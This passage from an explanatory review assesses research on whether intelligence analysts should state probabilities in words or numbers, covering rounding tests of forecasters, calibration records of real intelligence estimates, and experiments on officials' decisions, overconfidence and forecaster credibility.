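| Confidence levels | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
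| Equal-step scale | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| ICD 203 scale | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Under the current US scale, most forecasters lose very little. The mean Brier score across all forecasters was 0.153, so a 0.7 percent loss is about 0.001. This loss is small but distinguishable from chance, even though Friedman and colleagues cautiously counted the 380 questions, not the 888,328 forecasts, as their sample. They concede that a difference of a few percentage points will often not matter to a decision, but argue that over many decisions it will sometimes be critical.

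The case against estimative verbs and confidence levels is much stronger. An agency that writes "we assess with high confidence" and gives no probability discards much of the information that even an untrained volunteer's forecast contains. The size of this loss depends on treating confidence levels as rough probabilities, which the study justifies because analysts often use them that way. An agency that states both a probability and a confidence level would avoid the loss.

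Superforecasters lose more accuracy than other forecasters on every scale, but the mean losses exaggerate the difference. A forecaster who gives 99 percent to an event that happens scores 0.0001. Rounding that forecast to 75 percent raises the score to 0.0625, which is 625 times as high, and a few such questions are enough to produce an average loss of 562 percent. With the ICD 203 scale, the median loss for superforecasters is 1.7 percent, still about twice the median for all forecasters.

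### Whether easy questions explain the result

Friedman and colleagues tested whether rounding loses accuracy only on easy questions, such as whether a president will still be in office next week. They set aside 109,240 "lay-ups", forecasts of at most 5 or at least 95 percent made within two weeks of a question's closing. They then divided the rest into three equal groups by time horizon and found broadly the same losses in each. The result also held when they replaced each forecast with the average of the forecasts in its step instead of the step's midpoint. This matters because a regular reader might learn that an agency's "very likely" tends to mean 90 percent.

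They also tried a logarithmic scoring rule, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened and penalizes confident mistakes severely. Rounding still worsened scores, except at the two ends of the scale, where it improved the scores of ordinary forecasters. For forecasts below about 15 percent or above about 85 percent, rounding to the equal-step scale improved the median score of all forecasters by 7.5 percent under the logarithmic rule and 0.5 percent under the Brier rule.

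Rounding can improve extreme forecasts when forecasters are overconfident, because it removes some of their unjustified certainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reports that events the project's forecasters gave a 95 percent chance happened closer to 85 percent of the time. If the true frequency is 85 percent, a forecast of 95 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.1375, and rounding it to 92.9 percent improves this to about 0.134. Superforecasters were not overconfident in this way, and the same rounding made their median score at the extremes 32 percent worse.

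The evidence from the middle of the scale goes against Lowenthal. Both of his figures, 60 and 70 percent, fall within the fifth of the seven equal steps, which runs from 57 to 71 percent. Merging the forecasts within that step worsened the average Brier score of all forecasters by 2.3 percent. That should not happen if the choice between 60 and 70 were only a matter of conviction, so the gut feeling behind it contained some information, though not much.

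For 375 of the questions, the researchers also looked for the smallest number of equal steps to which forecasts could be rounded without a statistically detectable median loss of accuracy. The average was 6.1, and 42 percent of these questions needed more than seven. A question's region and topic did little to predict the number.

### Who can use finer numbers

Friedman and colleagues ran the same test on individuals. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 steps. Among all forecasters, accuracy best predicted how many steps a person could use, and a Brier score one standard deviation better went with about one and a half more steps. People who answered more questions, had the project's training or worked in its teams could also use more steps. Numeracy, education and several measures of thinking style barely predicted the number of steps.

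The researchers conclude that agencies can develop useful precision without recruiting mathematicians. The claim that precision can be developed is fairly secure, because the study randomly assigned forecasters to training and teams. The finding on numeracy is weaker than it appears, because the analysis compares people with equal Brier scores. Mellers and colleagues report that the project's better forecasters were more numerate, so numeracy may still contribute to precision by making people more accurate.

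In the regression, the forecasts of an otherwise average man who was not a superforecaster and had neither training nor a team supported a scale of only about three steps. Training and teamwork together added about one, which still left fewer than the seven steps of the official scale. However, the test understates people's ability because it can detect a small loss of accuracy from rounding only in someone who has made many forecasts. For the same reason, Friedman and colleagues cannot say how much of the advantage of answering many questions comes from practice and how much from having more data.

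### What the rounding test leaves out

The project never assigned anyone to forecast in words. Friedman and colleagues note that this would be hard to score, since nobody can say whether "high confidence" was closer to the truth than 80 percent. But by rounding numeric forecasts, they assume that an analyst who writes "likely" first has a number in mind. Someone who thinks in words from the start might reason better or worse, and researchers can't find out which by rounding.

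The test also assumes that readers take each word to mean the midpoint of its range. Experiments on interpretation show that they do not, so the test understates the loss from using words. The loss on the ICD 203 scale is small largely because its end steps are narrow, but people misread the phrases for those steps most often. If an analyst means 3 percent by "remote chance" and the reader understands 23, as Ho and colleagues' Canadian analysts did on average, the expected score is 137 percent worse. The 0.7 percent loss therefore applies when readers know the scale's ranges, as they would if the report printed them beside the words.

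Friedman and colleagues do not claim that their volunteers represent foreign policy analysts. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, so the study does not test estimates that look several years ahead. It also covers only future events, whereas the question about the compound in Abbottabad concerned a present fact. The researchers expect that people can judge present facts more finely than future events, but they had no data to test this.

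### Records of real intelligence forecasts

Whether the result applies to intelligence agencies depends partly on whether their analysts are overconfident or underconfident. Rounding can help an overconfident forecaster, but it is especially harmful to an underconfident one. Suppose an analyst gives 75 percent to events that happen 90 percent of the time. Her expected score is 0.1125, and rounding her forecast to 67.5 percent, the midpoint of "likely" in ICD 203, makes it 25 percent worse. Three studies have measured the calibration of real intelligence forecasts, and their results conflict.

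The most favourable record comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. In internal drafts, the analysts put a number after the probability word, as in "very unlikely [1/10]". The number could be 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 or 10 out of ten. Ninety-four percent of the forecasts fell on the correct side of 50 percent, and the mean Brier score was 0.074.

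The analysts were underconfident, most of all on hard questions and those more important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found they could correct most of the error by making the forecasts more extreme, such as by changing 75 percent to 90 and 90 to 100. This cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They warn other agencies against copying the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

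Alan Barnes had been director of the office whose forecasts he scored, according to Carleton University. But two outside experts judged the outcomes, and they agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both coded. The study excludes forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and those whose wording, such as "could" or "might", was too vague to convert to a number. Treating the vague forecasts as 50 percent probabilities raised the mean Brier score only to 0.097.

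The finished reports did not include the numbers. Dhami summarises an account of the office's experience in which Barnes observed that the analysts were reluctant to express uncertainty in figures. They thought it difficult to calculate a number for such events, and they worried that numbers would mislead. The figures they produced turned out to be informative, which addresses the first concern. But policymakers did not see them, so we can't tell from their record whether they would have misled anyone.

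A larger follow-up suggests that the skill did not depend on the internal numbers. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated the words in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. Good analysts who write in words can evidently make sound judgments, but it is unclear how much of that judgment reaches the reader.

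In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the first Canadian study but doubted how far it generalises. Tetlock's earlier research had found experts overconfident, but those experts often looked five years ahead or more and answered anonymously. The Canadian analysts had to defend their judgments to their managers, and 96 percent of their forecasts covered less than a year. More than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many questions were easy. Mandel and Barnes's coders had classified 55 percent as harder, but they did so after the fact, and Tetlock and Mellers ask, "Harder than what?" The 2017 study found no evidence that easy topics were the main reason for the good scores. Tetlock and Mellers also note that, over similar periods, the tournament's best teams had Brier scores close to those of the Canadian analysts, which makes the tournament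 more relevant to professionals.

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, assessed 199 judgments from US intelligence estimates of 1957 to 1966 about whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent were correct overall, but the analysts were grossly overconfident at first and became well calibrated in about two years. The paper's online appendix shows that in 1957 and 1958, only 6 of the 14 predictions that expressed certainty came true, as did 6 of the 17 with odds of 75 percent. From 1960 on, 29 of the 31 predictions that expressed certainty came true, as did 25 of the 33 with odds of 75 percent.

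Miller concludes that the estimators learned from early failures. The other explanations he considers include new satellites and a retreat into vaguer language, but the satellites mostly watched countries other than those where the estimates improved, and the share of judgments too vague to score did not rise. Over the whole period, 54 judgments, about a fifth of the total, were too vague to score, even though Sherman Kent's own board supervised the estimates. The sample of 199 judgments is also less varied than its size suggests. West Germany and Japan account for 20 each, so one correct view of either country counts many times.

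Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner studied more recent US reports, from 2012 to 2014, and found the worst calibration of the three. They drew 99 questions from 41 reports that gave forecasts in words, and asked experienced analysts who had not written the reports to state the probability implied for each question. Only 8 of the 24 events that these readers put at 60 to 80 percent happened, which suggests overconfidence. Only 1 of the 29 they put at 20 to 40 percent happened, which suggests underconfidence in that range. A prediction market inside the intelligence agencies on the same questions was closer to the outcomes on average and better calibrated, though its calibration was still not good.

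Those probabilities may not match what the reports' writers believed. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' figures differed by at least 50 percentage points. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, objected that the figures followed the readers' own opinions about the events. If so, the study cannot establish that the writers forecast badly. It does show that experienced colleagues could not reliably recover a probability from the text, as critics of verbal estimates would expect.

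Much of the disagreement between the three records comes from differences in their data and questions. The Canadian analysts supplied their own numbers, whereas Miller worked from the wording of old estimates, and Stastny and Lehner relied on other people's readings. Most of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year, while the proliferation estimates usually covered ten years. Analysts' habits may also vary with the criticism they have received. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, suggest that training that warns only against overconfidence can push analysts into underconfidence.

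Only the Canadian data would allow a rounding test on professionals' own numbers, and that test would be limited. The ICD 203 scale would merge the office's 60 and 75 percent into a single "likely", but the analysts were allowed only nine values, so there is no way to tell whether they could have used finer ones. Mandel and Barnes measured how good the numbers were but didn't test how much accuracy would be lost by rounding them.

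## What numbers do to decision makers and to analysts

Some officials accept that probability words are vague but still oppose percentages because they expect percentages to do harm. In January 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood in its reports. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested two fears often cited as reasons to avoid numbers.

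The first fear is that a number makes a guess look scientific. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq explained that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Misled decision makers might support risky actions too readily, since people prefer to bet on known odds. They might also give the analysts' judgment too much weight, which would make good options look better and bad ones worse, or they might see no need to wait for more information.

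The second fear is that analysts think about uncertainty in words and would make avoidable mistakes with numbers, as people do when they write in a second language. They might become too cautious because they can't reinterpret a number after the event to escape blame, as they can a vague phrase. Or they might become too certain. An analyst who is nearly sure may start from 100 percent and come down only to 90 or 95, whereas "very likely" on the ICD 203 scale covers probabilities as low as 80 percent.

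The researchers tested these predictions on 407 officials at two US military colleges and about 3,000 people recruited online. Most of the officials were US officers at about the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

### A hostage rescue in words and in numbers

In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed operation and rated their support for it and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale. In one scenario, ISIS holds three American aid workers, whom US intelligence has traced to a compound in Manbij, Syria, and Special Forces have rehearsed a rescue. Some participants, chosen at random, read the analysts' estimates in words from the equal-step scale, and the others read them as percentages. The last column of the table gives the usual reading of each word,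 from a review of earlier studies by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz.

| Event | In words | In numbers | Usual reading of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, Special Forces get them out alive | very likely | 80% | 85% |
| ISIS wounds or kills US soldiers | even chance | 50% | 50% |
| The raid wounds or kills civilians | unlikely | 35% | 16% |
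| ISIS kills the hostages if the raid fails | almost certainly | 95% | 86% |

This is the neutral version. In the pessimistic version the hostages had an even chance of being at the compound, and in the optimistic version they were "very likely", or 80 percent likely, to be there. The main group, 208 officials from the National War College, also judged a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents, as did the online respondents. A second group, 199 officials from Air University, saw only the neutral version of the rescue.

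Numbers did not increase support for action. In the second group, average support for the raid was 5.33 among those who read words and 4.52 among those who read numbers, while average support for waiting was 3.14 and 4.11, respectively. Across all the scenarios, numbers lowered support by 0.45 points among the online respondents. The drop in the main group of officials was only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. Numbers also did not exaggerate the appeal of good options, since support did not rise significantly even in the optimistic versions.

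The large effect in the second group is partly due to the choice of scenario. In the neutral version of the rescue scenario, support fell by 0.92 points in the main group and 0.98 in the online group, close to the 0.81 in the second group. For the drone strike and the aid plan, the main group showed no clear effect in any version. The evidence that numbers do not encourage rash action is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally make officials more cautious.

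Friedman and colleagues leave open why support fell. Confusion is an unlikely reason, because participants who saw numbers were, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions. Numbers may have made the risks easier to combine, as they did in the arithmetic experiments. The chance that the hostages are at the compound and the soldiers get them out is 0.65 × 0.80 = 52 percent, close to even.

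The verbal version may also have described a safer mission than the numeric version. A reader who gave the words their usual meanings would put the chance of success at 0.69 × 0.85, or about 59 percent, and the risk to civilians at less than half the figure in the numeric version. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing numbers from the effect of learning that the odds were worse than the words suggested. An agency that replaced its words with the midpoints of their official ranges would produce both effects.

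Both versions also included a warning that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. A percentage without that warning might look more scientific, so the result applies most directly to reports that include one. More caution is not always better, since, as the researchers point out, the right decision is sometimes to act on incomplete information.

### Answering in words and in numbers

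In the second experiment, the officials from the National War College and 1,561 online respondents estimated probabilities themselves. Most of the questions were factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Five were forecasts, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would be dead or out of Syria within six months. Participants answered with either a percentage or one of the seven words on the equal-step scale.

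To score the words, the researchers converted them into numbers using the answers of participants who had given percentages. On the Russian question, for example, if the percentages within the "likely" step (57 to 71) averaged 66, every "likely" and every percentage within that step counted as 66 percent. The scores therefore do not reflect any gain or loss from distinctions finer than the seven steps, but in the rounding study ordinary forecasters lost only about 2 percent of their accuracy when their percentages were rounded to this scale.

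Officials who answered in numbers had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who answered in words. The table shows how much worse the numeric answers did under other scoring methods.

| Scoring method | Officials | Online respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentage within each step, by question | 14% | 11% |
| The same averages, with a logarithmic rule | 17% | 15% |
| Midpoint of each equal step | 11% | 10% |
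| ICD 203 ranges | 8% | 5% |
| Usual readings of the words | 6% | 4% |

The last two methods allow for participants who did not use the words as the scale defined them. On the equal-step scale, "remote" covers everything up to 14 percent, but a participant might use it only for risks of one or two percent. Under the usual readings, "almost certain" and an answer of 100 percent both count as 86 percent, so a participant who answered 100 percent and was wrong is penalized less. The gap shrank under both methods but remained statistically significant.

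Friedman and colleagues attribute the gap to certitude, the distance of an answer from 50 percent. The officials' numeric answers averaged 26 points from the middle, compared with 19 for their verbal answers, and participants who used numbers chose the ends of the scale much more often. People apparently need less conviction to write "90 percent" than to choose a word of equivalent strength. In the researchers' statistical model, the two formats score the same at 50 percent, which is almost inevitable because that answer earns 0.25 whatever the truth is. The gap widens as answers become more certain, and for officials' answers of 10 or 90 percent, numeric answers score about 0.05 worse than verbal ones in the model.

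This gap may come from the scale rather than from how people think. "Almost certain" sounds like a strong claim, so participants may have avoided it even when their beliefs fell within its official range, and scored better as a result. The researchers raise this possibility, and a third group choosing among seven numeric ranges would have helped to test it. The comparison to a second language also implies that the gap should be largest among people who are bad with numbers, but the researchers found no sign that it depended on numeracy, education or native language.

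The gap depended on skill. It fell to 5 percent among officials when the worst-scoring quarter of participants was excluded, and it was no longer statistically significant among officials who scored better than the median. The researchers suspect that the problem mainly affects people who make little effort, and that training would reduce it. But if answering in numbers makes people score worse, more of those who did so will be in the bottom quarter, so removing that quarter will shrink the gap whatever its cause. The better-scoring half of the officials was also only about a hundred people, too few to rule out a modest difference.

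The researchers conclude that their results on balance support the advocates of numbers, as long as they don't claim that precision is a "free lunch". They add that words have drawbacks too, since the Defense Intelligence Agency's system requires analysts and readers to remember what 34 terms mean. Their optimism rests partly on evidence from elsewhere, including the success of training in the Good Judgment Project and the underconfidence of the Canadian analysts. They did not test whether training would close the gap between numbers and words.

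### Overconfidence in both formats

Friedman's later, larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries at four military and intelligence colleges between 2015 and 2023. The National War College supplied the first class, according to a Dartmouth news report, *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). The study includes that college's 2015 class, so it appears to contain the officials from the earlier experiments and is not fully independent of them.

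When these officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 57 percent of the time. They were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they gave a chance of zero or 100 percent. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. The statements they rated as more probable were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled its benefit.

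In four rounds of the survey, Friedman randomly assigned some participants to answer in words from the equal-step scale. They were overconfident too. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time. He concludes that his main findings do not depend on whether officials answer in numbers or words.

That is correct about the direction of the error, but it doesn't show that the two formats are equally accurate. Suppose that 60 percent of some statements are true. Someone who gives each statement a probability of 80 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.28, and someone who gives each 90 percent has an expected score of 0.33. Both are overconfident, but the second is less accurate.

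The study's figures suggest that the officials did somewhat better with words. Statements they called "almost certain", which means about 86 to 100 percent on this scale, were true 68 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for statements they gave a 95 percent chance. The difference was larger for unlikely statements. Those they called "remote" were true 12 percent of the time, which is within the official range, while those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. These comparisons are rough, because the questions changed from round to round and only some rounds included verbal answers. But they agree with the 2017 finding that people overstate their certainty more when they use numbers.

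By asking for numbers, Friedman also found a bias that would be hard to measure in words. He asked some officials how likely it was that the Nigerian group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110 percent, so officials tended to believe whichever statement they saw. This supports Friedman and Zeckhauser's advice to list the possible outcomes.

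For the training, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes before the survey reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better by being less certain. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who were not trained. Almost all the improvement came from lower certitude, which averaged 23 points instead of 28.

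This is a 6 percent improvement for very little effort, but it is less than half of the 14 percent gap between numbers and words in the earlier experiment. The trained officials still did worse than if they had always answered 50 percent. Each official took only one survey, so the study can't show whether the effect lasted. Friedman mentions longer programmes that also worked, including a course of six videos that made intelligence analysts more accurate. Dartmouth reports that the colleges have since added the training from the study to their core courses.

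The surveys measured quick intuitions, whereas the underconfident Canadian analysts made considered forecasts. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman suggests that an analyst's organisation may correct, or even overcorrect, her natural overconfidence. If so, numbers could do much less harm in an agency that reviews its analysts' work than they did in a survey. Researchers would have to compare verbal and numerical estimates inside such an agency to find out.

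### Credibility and implied advice

The choice between words and numbers may also affect whether readers trust analysts after a surprise. Earlier experiments by Sarah Jenkins and colleagues had found that when an "unlikely" event happened, people thought better of a forecaster who had given a number. This suggested that numbers might protect analysts from blame.

Collins and Mandel tested the idea in two experiments with 258 and 601 participants from Canada and the United States. Each participant imagined consulting a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser either called a large rise "unlikely" or "likely", or put the chance at about 20% or 70% in the first experiment and 25% or 75% in the second. In the scenario, participants then followed the forecast, by buying the shares or staying away, and ended up richer or poorer as a result. They rated the adviser's accuracy, the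 credit or blame he deserved, and how much they would trust him in future.

Using a number made the adviser more credible only when he had given a rise a low probability and the shares rose anyway. When he had given a rise a low probability and the shares fell, participants found him more credible if he had used a word instead of a number. The format made no difference for high probabilities. An analyst who switches to numbers would therefore lose less credibility when an improbable event happens, but would gain less when it does not, which is more common.

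Collins and Mandel attribute this to which outcome a phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely" draws attention to the chance that the shares won't rise, and sounds like advice not to buy. "About a 20 percent chance" draws some attention to the possible rise, so the advice is less clear and the adviser gets less credit or blame for it. In the second experiment, participants who read "unlikely" said it conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and those who read a low percentage said the opposite. With "likely" the difference was too small to be sure of. How well the implied advice turned out also predicted the adviser's credibility much better than the forecast's numerical accuracy did.

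Intelligence analysts are supposed to inform policy without arguing for it, but the words they choose for a probability can imply advice. An analyst who writes that a raid is "unlikely" to harm civilians may seem to be recommending the raid, while one who writes that there is "some chance" of harm may seem to be warning against it, even if both have the same probability in mind. A policymaker's known wishes can also influence which phrase an analyst picks. Collins and Mandel propose that analysts give forecasts in numbers and, when a policymaker asks for advice, give it openly and with reasons.

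The evidence for this proposal is weaker than the argument for it, because it comes from lay people judging one invented investment and only two probability words. The paper is also inconsistent on an important comparison. According to one sentence in its results, low percentages conveyed a recommendation more clearly than "unlikely" did, but according to its discussion, "unlikely" was clearer. Numbers may not be neutral either. Collins and Mandel note that even a low percentage tends to draw attention to the possibility that the event will happen, so a reader could take "a 20 percent chance" of a large profit as encouragement to buy.
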